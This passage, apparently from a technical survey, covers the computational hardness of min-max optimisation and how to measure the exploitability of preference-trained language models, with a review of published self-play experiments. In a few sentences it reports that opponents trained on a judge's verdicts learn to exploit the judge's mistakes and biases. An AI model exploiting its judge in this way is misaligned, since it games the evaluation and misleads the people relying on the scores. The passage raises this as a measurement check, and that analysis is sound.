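A global solution may not exist unless the objective is convex in the variable being minimised over and concave in the one being maximised over. Suppose one player chooses x to minimise (x − y)² and the other chooses y to maximise it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. Whenever x and y differ, the first player does better by moving x to y, and whenever they are equal, the second does better by moving y away. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that deciding whether a game has even an approximate global solution is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Stationary points do exist, but finding them is hard too.

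### Why minimisation is easier

Suppose a function's gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Away from the edges of the strategy set, a gradient step of size 1/L then lowers the function by at least ‖gradient‖²/(2L). If the function varies by at most 1 in total and L = 1, at most 20,000 steps can start at points where the gradient is longer than 0.01, regardless of the number of variables. This limit exists because the function's value is a potential, which falls at every step but cannot fall by more than 1 in total.

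In a min-max game, one player tries to lower the payoff and the other tries to raise it. Suppose the payoff is xy, where each player picks −1 or 1 and x minimises. From (1, 1), x switches to −1, then y switches to −1, then x returns to 1, and then y returns to 1. The payoff goes 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, and the players are back where they started. Daskalakis and colleagues identify this cycling as the main difference from minimisation. With many variables, a path of such moves can be extremely long before it ends, and it may be impossible to tell from the payoff how far along the path the players are.

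### PPAD and CLS

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its standard problem, End-of-a-Line, uses a graph with 2ⁿ points, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. A short program gives the neighbours of any point. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end, which must exist because a line in a finite graph has two ends. But following the line can take about 2ⁿ steps, or 10³⁰ for n = 100, and nobody knows an efficient method.

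A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for it would also solve End-of-a-Line efficiently. It is PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete, and so is finding the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. Nobody has proved that these problems need more than polynomial time, but decades of work have produced no efficient method.

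CLS (continuous local search) is a smaller class. In its version of End-of-a-Line, every point also has a number that increases along each arrow, which rules out loops. Minimisation belongs to CLS because the amount the function has fallen can serve as that number. Minimisation is hard only when the required accuracy is extreme, such as ε = 2^(−d), because otherwise 1/ε² steps are few enough to run. Min-max problems are PPAD-hard even at moderate accuracy, where ε shrinks only like a power of 1/d.

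### Constraints that tie the players together

Daskalakis and colleagues studied pairs (x, y) from which neither player can gain ε by moving a distance of at most δ. The difficulty of finding such a pair depends on δ. If the payoff changes by at most G per unit of distance, every pair qualifies when δ is below ε/G. For example, with G = 1 and ε = 0.01, any weights are a local equilibrium within a radius of 0.005. For δ below √(2ε/L), a solution always exists, but they prove that finding one is PPAD-complete. They also prove that a black-box method can need a number of queries exponential in d.

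Their proof needs coupled constraints, which make one player's permitted moves depend on the other's current strategy. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, show why. Let F be any vector field, let x minimise and y maximise

f(x, y) = (x − y) · F(x),

and require x and y to stay close in every coordinate. The gradient in x is then approximately F(x), and the gradient in y is exactly −F(x), so gradient descent-ascent moves both players in the direction −F(x). Ordinary gradient descent can only follow the gradient of a single function, which never leads round in a circle. Here the players can follow any field, including one whose resting points encode a PPAD-hard problem.

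The problem is hard even when F is linear, which makes the payoff quadratic in x and linear in y. Without the coupled constraints, known methods would solve this game because one side is concave, so the hardness comes from the constraints. Bernasconi and colleagues also show that even a game with a bilinear payoff becomes PPAD-hard if each player has its own constraint that depends on the other's choice. Convex-concave games remain tractable if both players share a single convex constraint, such as a cap on the KL divergence between their policies.

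In the usual preference game, each policy has its own fixed set of options, so these results do not apply to it.

### Separate constraints

In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (February 2026), Bernasconi and Castiglioni prove that finding an ε-stationary point is PPAD-hard even when the players' constraints are not coupled. Each player picks d numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the other does, and the algorithm is given programs for a smooth payoff and its gradient. No algorithm can find an ε-stationary point in time polynomial in d and 1/ε unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time.

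Hardness proofs for general-sum games usually make one player imitate the other. In a zero-sum game, the other player would then gain by avoiding the match, so Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead combine two PPAD-hard problems.

- **PureCircuit** is a network of logic gates whose wiring may contain loops. The task is to label each node 0, 1 or "undetermined" so that every gate's rule holds. For example, a NOR gate must output 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1.
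- **LinVI** gives a matrix D and a vector c and asks for a point z in the cube [0, 1]^m with (Dz + c) · (z' − z) ≥ 0 for every z' in the cube. Such a z is a resting point of the linear field −(Dz + c).

In the game, x and y each choose one vector for every circuit node. The node counts as 1 if its two vectors are far apart and as 0 if they are close. For each node, the payoff contains a product sH, where s is the value the node should have given its gate's inputs, and H depends only on the node's two vectors.

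If s = 0, the product is zero. The remaining terms move one player away from the other, which follows in the same direction until both reach the edge of the cube, so the vectors end up close, as they should. If s = 1, H should drive the vectors apart, but a fixed-point argument shows that for any H that is zero when the vectors are equal, there is still a stationary point with equal vectors.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore allow such points but make them hard to find. They build H from the function (x − y) · F(x) used in the coupled proofs, with F taken from LinVI. If the vectors stay close when they should be apart, they give a solution to LinVI. At every stationary point of the game, either all gates are correct, which gives a solution to PureCircuit, or some gate is faulty, which gives a solution to LinVI. Both problems encode the same End-of-a-Line instance, so a solution to either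 one solves that instance.

A node's vectors also affect the gates it feeds, which disturbs the players' incentives at that node. To offset this, the construction gives each node n copies of its vectors, with a different correction for each copy. The disturbance grows only like log n, while the corrections cover a wider range, so in some copies the two nearly cancel.

### A bound on queries

In PureCircuit, the method receives the whole wiring diagram as input, so the February proof doesn't bound the number of queries, and its conclusion depends on PPAD problems being hard. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues added a gate whose output a method can learn only by querying it. They prove that finding an ε-stationary point can take exponentially many queries in d, even when ε shrinks only like a power of 1/d. The strategy sets are again separate cubes.

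This bound needs no unproved assumption, and it holds even for methods with unlimited computing time between queries. It applies to extragradient, optimistic updates, Adam and all forms of gradient descent-ascent, whatever the step sizes, because these methods get information about the game only through gradients.

### Quadratic payoffs

The payoffs in these proofs are complicated, so it was unclear whether simpler ones would make the problem easier. In June 2026, two groups independently proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic payoffs. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that it remains PPAD-hard when the payoff contains no squares and each variable appears in at most three terms. If every product pairs one player's variable with the other's, the game is convex-concave and linear programming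 solves it, so these hard cases must include products of one player's own variables, such as x₁x₂.

The proof starts from a cubic payoff and replaces the cubic terms with quadratic ones. On [0, 1], the curve x³ is close to the highest of many tangent lines, and the tangent at p is 3p²x − 2p³. An extra variable determines which tangent is used, so the term becomes a product of that variable and x.

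*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) derives the quadratic result from games between teams whose members share a payoff but randomise independently. With one player on each side, the game is an ordinary zero-sum game, which linear programming solves. Finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete when a team of two or more faces a single player, and PPAD-complete when both teams have two players. The CLS result applies when the equilibrium must be computed to extreme accuracy, and efficient methods exist for moderate accuracy.

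### One number per player

Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, consider the smallest case, in which each player picks one number between 0 and 1. They prove that finding an ε-approximate fixed point of gradient descent-ascent is CLS-hard and that any deterministic method needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries. Making ε a million times smaller therefore multiplies this lower bound by 1,000. By comparison, repeated halving can find a zero of a continuous function of one variable a million times more accurately with only 20 more queries.

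This matters only when someone needs many digits of precision. With two variables, searching a grid of about 1/ε² points finds a solution, so a game over two settings, such as the sampling temperatures of two fixed models, is not hard in practice.

### Self-play looks for symmetric solutions

When one network plays against itself, both players always have the same weights, so training can only settle at a symmetric stationary point, where x = y. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that finding such a point is PPAD-complete a year before the general problem was settled. Let x minimise and y maximise

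f(x, y) = ½ yᵀAy − ½ xᵀAx + yᵀCx,

where both are distributions over n options, A is symmetric and Cᵀ = −C. Swapping the players reverses the sign of f, as in the preference game after subtracting ½.

At y = x, the maximiser's gradient is Rx, where R = A + C. The pair (x, x) is stationary exactly when x is a symmetric equilibrium of the game with payoffs R, meaning that no option earns more against x than x itself does. Since R can be any matrix, this game can be general-sum, and finding a symmetric equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-hard.

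In probability space, the preference game has A equal to zero, so linear programming can solve it. The game also stays convex-concave if A curves each player's payoff downwards in that player's own strategy, as a penalty does. The hard cases arise only when a player's payoff curves upwards in that player's own strategy, which is common in weight space.

The proof also covers two separate players that start from the same strategy and follow the same rule, because their strategies stay identical. Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and optimistic updates all work this way. The proof does not cover players that update in turn, but the February theorem rules out any efficient general method.

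Symmetry doesn't make a game easier to solve either, because any game f becomes symmetric if each player chooses a strategy for both roles. If the first player picks (x, y) and the second picks (x', y'), the payoff f(x, y') − f(x', y) changes sign when the players swap. At any stationary point of this new game, (x, y') is a stationary point of f. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a symmetric game has a stationary point where the two players' strategies clearly differ.

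They show that finding a symmetric equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two teams of three play a symmetric zero-sum game. This result applies almost directly to preference games. Suppose responses have three tokens and a policy chooses each token without seeing the others. The policy is then a team of three, with one player per token, and rescaling the payoffs of any such game gives a preference function over responses. It is therefore PPAD-hard to find a policy that cannot gain against a copy of itself by changing the distribution of any one token.

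If the policy can see its earlier tokens, it can produce any distribution over three-token responses, and linear programming solves the game in time polynomial in the vocabulary size. So the difficulty comes from what the policy cannot represent, not from cyclic preferences alone.

### What the theorems mean for training

These results are most useful for checking proofs. If a paper claims that a gradient method reaches a stationary point of every smooth game in polynomially many steps, the proof has an error or an unstated assumption. The table lists assumptions under which the hardness results don't apply.

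| Assumption | What a method can find | Example in preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Convex-concave payoff | A global equilibrium | Any distribution over a short list of responses |
| Concave on one side | A local solution | A network against a weighted list of annotator groups or fixed attacks |
| Convex-concave in the outputs, which the weights control well | An equilibrium of the output game | Very wide networks, or regression with accurate fits |
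| A start near a stable solution | That solution | Possibly fine-tuning with a strong KL penalty, which keeps the regularised equilibrium near the reference policy |
| Very few variables | A stationary point, by grid search | Choosing one or two sampling settings |

Kalavasis and colleagues mention another option, accepting a weaker solution that resembles a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on each other.

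Even polynomial-time algorithms can be impractical. In probability space, the preference game is convex-concave but has about 10^5000 variables. Moving to weight space reduces that number, but the game is then no longer convex-concave. Practical methods therefore have to exploit some further structure.

Nobody has shown whether human preferences and transformers produce games like the ones in these proofs, whose payoffs encode logic circuits. The quadratic result, however, makes it harder to dismiss the hard games as needing exotic payoffs. Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that hardness is a more fundamental reason than non-convexity for the difficulty of training GANs. Hardness explains why no remedy works for every game, but it can't be used to diagnose a particular run. For example, multiplicative weights spirals outwards in the A, B, C game, which linear programming solves at once.

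In the games developers actually train, finding an approximate stationary point can be trivial, because setting one logit of a softmax policy very high is enough.

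## Measure how far a trained model is from equilibrium

A gradient near zero proves little, so the way to test a claim of equilibrium is to estimate the model's exploitability by playing against it. Developers can't try every opponent, but they can train new ones against the finished model and report how often those opponents win.

### Run the code on a game with a known answer

Bugs are hard to spot in sampled text, so the first run should use the A, B, C game. A softmax over three logits replaces the language model, and the table of win rates replaces the judge. The code should then reproduce these results:

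- One multiplicative-weights step of size 1 from the uniform policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 35.6%, 32.2% and 32.2%.
- With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, a method for the penalised game settles at 43.7%, 19.6% and 36.6%.
- A method for the original game settles at 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.
- An opponent trained against a frozen uniform policy learns to answer A and wins 56.7% of the time.

A method for the original game can pass its test even if the code rewards losing instead of winning, because reversing the sign reverses every margin but doesn't change the mixture against which all margins are zero. Adding the penalty reveals the error, since the reversed game then settles at about 24%, 28% and 48%. This check is worthwhile because several published formulas in this field contain sign errors, and it takes only a few minutes.

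Once the exact version works, you can replace the win rates with random verdicts sampled from them, using as many per step as the real run will. The distance between the policy and the known equilibrium then shows how well the method tolerates this noise.

### Win rates that show nothing

Every policy wins half its comparisons against itself, however bad it is, so the self-play win rate doesn't measure distance from equilibrium. Self-play can still test the judge. If the answer listed first wins 55% of the time, the judge favours that position, and the developer should have it compare each pair in both orders and average the two results.

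Beating the previous checkpoint is not much better evidence that a model is near equilibrium. Multiplicative weights moves probability towards responses that beat the current policy, so with exact win rates the new policy always beats the old one at least half the time. In the A, B, C game, this happens at every step even as the policy spirals away from equilibrium.

The win rate against the starting model can rank methods in the wrong order. In *COMAL*'s experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the COMAL model beat the starting model 90.4% of the time, less often than models trained by four rival methods, which did so 92.4% to 94.2% of the time. Yet COMAL beat all four in direct comparisons, with win rates between 60% and 79%.

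### Train a new opponent against the frozen model

The basic test has four steps.

1. Freeze the model and save several of its responses to each training prompt.
2. Start an opponent from the reference model and train it to beat those responses. The frozen model no longer changes, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the win rate as the reward.
3. Repeat with other random seeds and learning rates, and from other starting points, such as the frozen model itself and an early checkpoint.
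4. Choose the opponent with the highest win rate on one set of prompts, then measure it again on new prompts with newly sampled responses.

The estimate is the last win rate minus one half. An opponent can always win half the time by copying the model, so the estimate is zero if no opponent does better.

Apart from sampling error, the result is only a lower bound, because a better opponent may exist that training did not find. For example, Munos and colleagues trained one summarisation model for 10,000 steps solely to beat the starting model. It won 94.3% of the time, as judged by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. The twelve other trained models won 96.1% to 99.0% of the time against the same starting model. The model trained solely to beat the starting model also came last under the judge used in its training. Using it to measure the starting model's exploitability would have given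 an estimate at least 4.7 percentage points too low.

A failed attack therefore needs a control. If an opponent trained against the finished model wins only 51% of the time, the developer can run the same training against a model with a known weakness, such as the starting model. If the resulting opponent beats the weak model less often than existing models do, the 51% result is only weak evidence that the finished model is near equilibrium.

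The test takes about as much compute as an ordinary training run, and often less. Each of *COMAL*'s iterative runs took around 100 hours on eight GPUs for 18 rounds. Training an opponent for six rounds would take about a third of that, or some 270 GPU-hours.

An opponent that needs no training takes less compute. For each prompt, it draws 64 responses from the reference model, compares each with 32 saved answers from the frozen model, and submits the response that wins most often. This takes 2,048 comparisons per prompt, so it suits a fast learned judge and a few hundred prompts. It will usually miss responses that the reference model gives with probability well below 1/64.

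In a game with n players, the test involves freezing n − 1 copies of the model and training the remaining player. If the payoff is the average win rate over the other players, the result is the same as in the two-player test. When the model is a defender, the new opponent is a new attacker, as in AdvGame's tests with outside attackers.

### How many comparisons the test needs

If n comparisons are independent and the true win rate is near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × 0.5/√n. A margin of two percentage points requires about 2,400 comparisons, and a margin of one point requires about 9,600.

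Comparisons that share a prompt are usually not independent. If each prompt contributes m comparisons whose outcomes have correlation r, the effective sample size of n comparisons is n/(1 + (m − 1)r). For example, 2,400 comparisons from 240 prompts with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 860 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of 3.3 points. Adding new prompts therefore usually reduces the margin more than adding samples on old ones.

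Picking the best of several opponents adds a bias in the other direction. If ten opponents all have a true win rate of 50% and each is measured on 2,400 comparisons, the luckiest will appear to win about 51.6% of them. The last step of the procedure therefore measures the chosen opponent again on new data.

### Build and solve a matrix of checkpoints

Checkpoints saved during training can serve as opponents for the final model. Playing every checkpoint, including the final model, against every other gives a matrix of win rates. The highest win rate any checkpoint achieves against the final model, minus one half, is another lower bound on the final model's exploitability. The linear program used for small games finds the matrix's equilibrium. If that equilibrium gives the final model little or no weight, an earlier checkpoint or a mixture of them is better than the final model.

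The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. Munos and colleagues' 14 models form 91 pairs, so PaLM 2 had to make about 182,000 comparisons at 2,000 per pair.

Noise can create cycles in such a matrix. If three checkpoints are equally good, each measured result is a coin flip, and a quarter of the possible outcomes form a cycle. A cycle is evidence of non-transitive preferences only if all three margins are larger than their sampling errors. Preferably, this should hold on a second set of prompts, since a large matrix has many sets of three checkpoints that could form a cycle by chance.

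By this standard the published matrices contain no clear cycle. Among the 364 possible triples of Munos and colleagues' models, PaLM 2's verdicts produce only two cycles, including the weak one described earlier, and every margin in both is within the sampling error of up to 2.3 points. The training judge's verdicts put all 14 models in a single order. *EGPO* describes its own results as non-transitive because one method, MPO, scored lower than Nash-MD against the reference model but beat Nash-MD in direct comparisons. If the differences are real, they contradict Bradley-Terry, but they don't form a cycle, because both methods beat the reference model and the direct comparisons rank all the methods consistently.

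Training a new opponent against the equilibrium mixture, adding it to the matrix and solving again extends a solved matrix beyond its original checkpoints. In the A, B, C game, starting from a policy that always answers A, the best reply is C. Solving the matrix with A and C puts all the weight on C, and the best reply to C is B. Once the matrix contains all three responses, its solution is the true equilibrium. For language models the process may never finish, but each new opponent's win rate against the last mixture shows how exploitable that mixture was.

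### Separate the judge, the penalty and unfinished training

A model can lose to a new opponent because the judge misrepresents human preferences, because the KL penalty moved the equilibrium, or because training stopped too early, and each cause has a different remedy.

Let g(π) be the exploitability of π in the penalised game, that is, the most an opponent can gain when both players pay the penalty. It is zero at the regularised equilibrium. For any opponent π', rearranging the definition gives

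P_human(π' ≻ π) − ½ ≤ [P_human(π' ≻ π) − P_judge(π' ≻ π)] + τ[KL(π'‖μ) − KL(π‖μ)] + g(π).

The first bracket is the judge's error on this pair of policies. The next term is the most that the penalty can prevent training from correcting, and g(π) measures how incomplete the training is.

The formula for a best reply also gives g directly:

g(π) = τ log E[exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)] + τ KL(π‖μ) − ½, with y drawn from μ.

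With several prompts, the logarithm is computed for each prompt and then averaged. In the A, B, C game with τ = 0.1, the uniform policy has g = 0.012, while its exploitability in the original game is 0.067. The formula needs no trained opponent, but at τ = 0.1 one response can have up to 22,000 times the weight of another, so a small sample that misses the rare good responses will underestimate g. For language models, opponents trained with the same penalty are a useful second check.

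Comparing g with the result of training opponents without a penalty shows the effect of the penalty. At the regularised equilibrium for τ = 0.1, g is zero, but an opponent that always answers A still wins 52.2% of the time. More training will not reduce that win rate, so the developer has to lower τ or use a method that moves the reference. The bound is loose here, since it allows a win rate of 60.5%.

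Measuring the judge's error requires people to compare the new opponent's responses with the model's, because an opponent trained on the judge's verdicts will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge prefers the opponent 65% of the time and people prefer it 48% of the time, the opponent has exposed a fault in the judge and not necessarily in the model. Responses that people like and the judge undervalues are harder to find, because training on the judge's verdicts doesn't steer the opponent toward them. The test should therefore also include answers written by people or by unrelated models.

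A preference model's accuracy on old data is a weak substitute. The preference model that Munos and colleagues used for training agreed with about 78% of held-out human choices. It put the self-play model's win rate against the RLHF model at 74.1%, while PaLM 2 put it at 48.9%. The 74.1% figure comes from a table labelled as including the KL penalty, which could explain part of the gap. The RLHF model lost to nine of the other 13 models when the preference model judged the comparisons, but to only five when PaLM 2 did. It had been trained with a separate reward model, so it had less opportunity than the others to learn the preference model's biases.

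### What the published experiments measured

Methods that are tested for exploitability in small simulated games are tested only by win rate on language models. In image generation, the newest setting, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapts self-play to diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. The paper defines the duality gap, but its main results are win rates against the original models.

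| Method and source | Models and data | Judge in the main tests | Opponents in the tests | Exploitability or duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues | T5X-L, summaries from the TL;DR dataset | The training judge, and PaLM 2 Large | 13 other models from the same experiment | Not measured |
| COMAL, *COMAL* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback instructions | Same as in training | The starting model and rival methods | Only in a game with three responses |
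| EGPO, *EGPO* | Gemma-2-2B, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Same as in training | The reference model and five rival methods | Only in small simulated games |
| Nash Prox, Tiapkin and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, RLHFlow prompts | A separate, larger model | The starting model and two rival methods | Only in simulated games, with the penalty |
| Diff.-NPO, Hu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, Pick-a-Pic prompts | The same five scoring models as in training | The original model | Not measured |

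None of these experiments trained new opponents against the final models. The duality gap of Chen and colleagues' optimistic method has been measured, but only in random games with ten responses.

*COMAL* has the largest gains over strong competing methods. On Llama it beat the two best, iterative IPO and INPO, in 60.2% and 64.2% of comparisons, and on Qwen in 56.9% and 57.9%. AlpacaEval has 805 test instructions, which gives a sampling error of about 3.4 points, so the wins are unlikely to be chance. COMAL beat every other model in its table, so it is the equilibrium of the game restricted to those models. This does not establish the paper's theoretical guarantee of a win rate of at least 50% against any policy.

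The experiment also could not test how COMAL handles cycles. Its judge averages the win probabilities of two Bradley-Terry reward models, r₁ and r₂, with equal weight. The average exceeds one half when

σ(r₁(y) − r₁(y')) > 1 − σ(r₂(y) − r₂(y')) = σ(r₂(y') − r₂(y)),

and since σ is increasing, this happens exactly when r₁(y) + r₂(y) > r₁(y') + r₂(y'). The sum of the two rewards therefore ranks all responses to a prompt, and no cycle among them is possible. An equilibrium is simply to give the response with the highest sum. COMAL's better results must come from something other than its ability to handle cycles, perhaps from steadier training.

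Hu and colleagues' training labels have a similar limitation. For each prompt, the model generates eight images, five scoring models rank them, and the average rank determines the winner and the loser. This puts each batch of eight in a single order, possibly with ties. Averaged over the five scorers, the trained models beat the originals in 72.6% to 78.9% of comparisons. They were also 1.5 to 5.0 points ahead of the best rival on each of three prompt sets and both image models. The same scorers chose the training pairs, so the gains may partly reflect their shared biases.

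*COMAL*'s lead is weaker when GPT-4 is the judge. On the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks, COMAL scored higher than iterative IPO in only one of four comparisons (53.5 against 50.6 for Llama on AlpacaEval). Both benchmarks compare each model with a fixed opponent, so these scores do not contradict the direct results, but they do not confirm them either.

Tiapkin and colleagues avoid this problem by training with a 2-billion-parameter judge and testing with a separate 27-billion-parameter one. Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4%. The 99.9% confidence intervals are ±1.7 points, which corresponds to more than 9,000 comparisons per pair. This is good evidence that Nash Prox improved on those two methods. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of the test because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 processor-hours with the existing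 code.

*EGPO*'s models beat the rival methods in every matchup, but some margins were small. The narrowest was a 50.6% win rate against MPO, which would take about 27,000 comparisons to distinguish from 50%.

Munos and colleagues say their experiments show that the approach can work in practice, not that it beats RLHF. They did not tune each method separately. The experiments are still useful because they include a full matrix under two judges, which few later papers provide.

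### Signs of failure

Some problems show up before anyone trains a new opponent. The table lists the likely causes and a check that can distinguish between them.

| Sign | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates against fixed opponents rise and fall repeatedly | The policy is circling the equilibrium, or the samples are too small | Play the current model against checkpoints from much earlier, then halve the step size |
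| Responses keep getting longer | The judge rewards length, and the length cap may set the equilibrium | Compare responses of equal length, and repeat a short run with a different cap |
| The model gives almost the same response every time | That response beats the rest, or the softmax has saturated | Train a new opponent from the reference model |
| A new opponent wins easily after little training | Training is unfinished, or the penalty has moved the equilibrium | Compute g(π), then compare opponents trained with and without the penalty |
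| Results change with the judge | The model has learned one judge's biases | Ask people about pairs on which the judges disagree |
| Performance drops suddenly after several good rounds | The updates are too large or the penalty is too weak | Return to the last good checkpoint and strengthen the penalty |

A policy that circles can beat its recent predecessors and lose to much older ones, so comparing it with only the last two or three checkpoints will not reveal the problem. Exploitability can rise for a while even in a run that eventually succeeds. In Tiapkin and colleagues' simulated games, it rose and fell under every rival method they tested. A developer should look at several full swings in exploitability before deciding whether they are shrinking.

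In *COMAL*'s Llama experiments, Iterative IPO and INPO improved for six rounds and deteriorated rapidly in the seventh, while the same methods stayed stable on Qwen. The paper suggests that the Llama model was easier to damage because it had already been trained extensively. Raising the penalty on each update from 0.002 to 0.1 stopped the collapse but limited the gains. The COMAL algorithm used 0.002 for the first six rounds and 0.1 after that, so its advantage on Llama partly reflects this schedule. Its smaller lead on Qwen is the fairer comparison, because all the methods kept the same setting throughout.

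Collapse to one response is the most ambiguous sign. The model may have reached the equilibrium, if that response beats all the others, or training may have failed, as in the one-number network described earlier. The two cases look identical in a training log and can be distinguished only by testing the model against an opponent that tries other responses.

Judges can disagree within a single experiment. On one of Hu and colleagues' prompt sets, their version of SDXL beat the original in 85.0% of comparisons on a score for visual appeal, but in only 45.8% on CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. An average over the five judges hides this loss, so a developer should report each judge's results separately.
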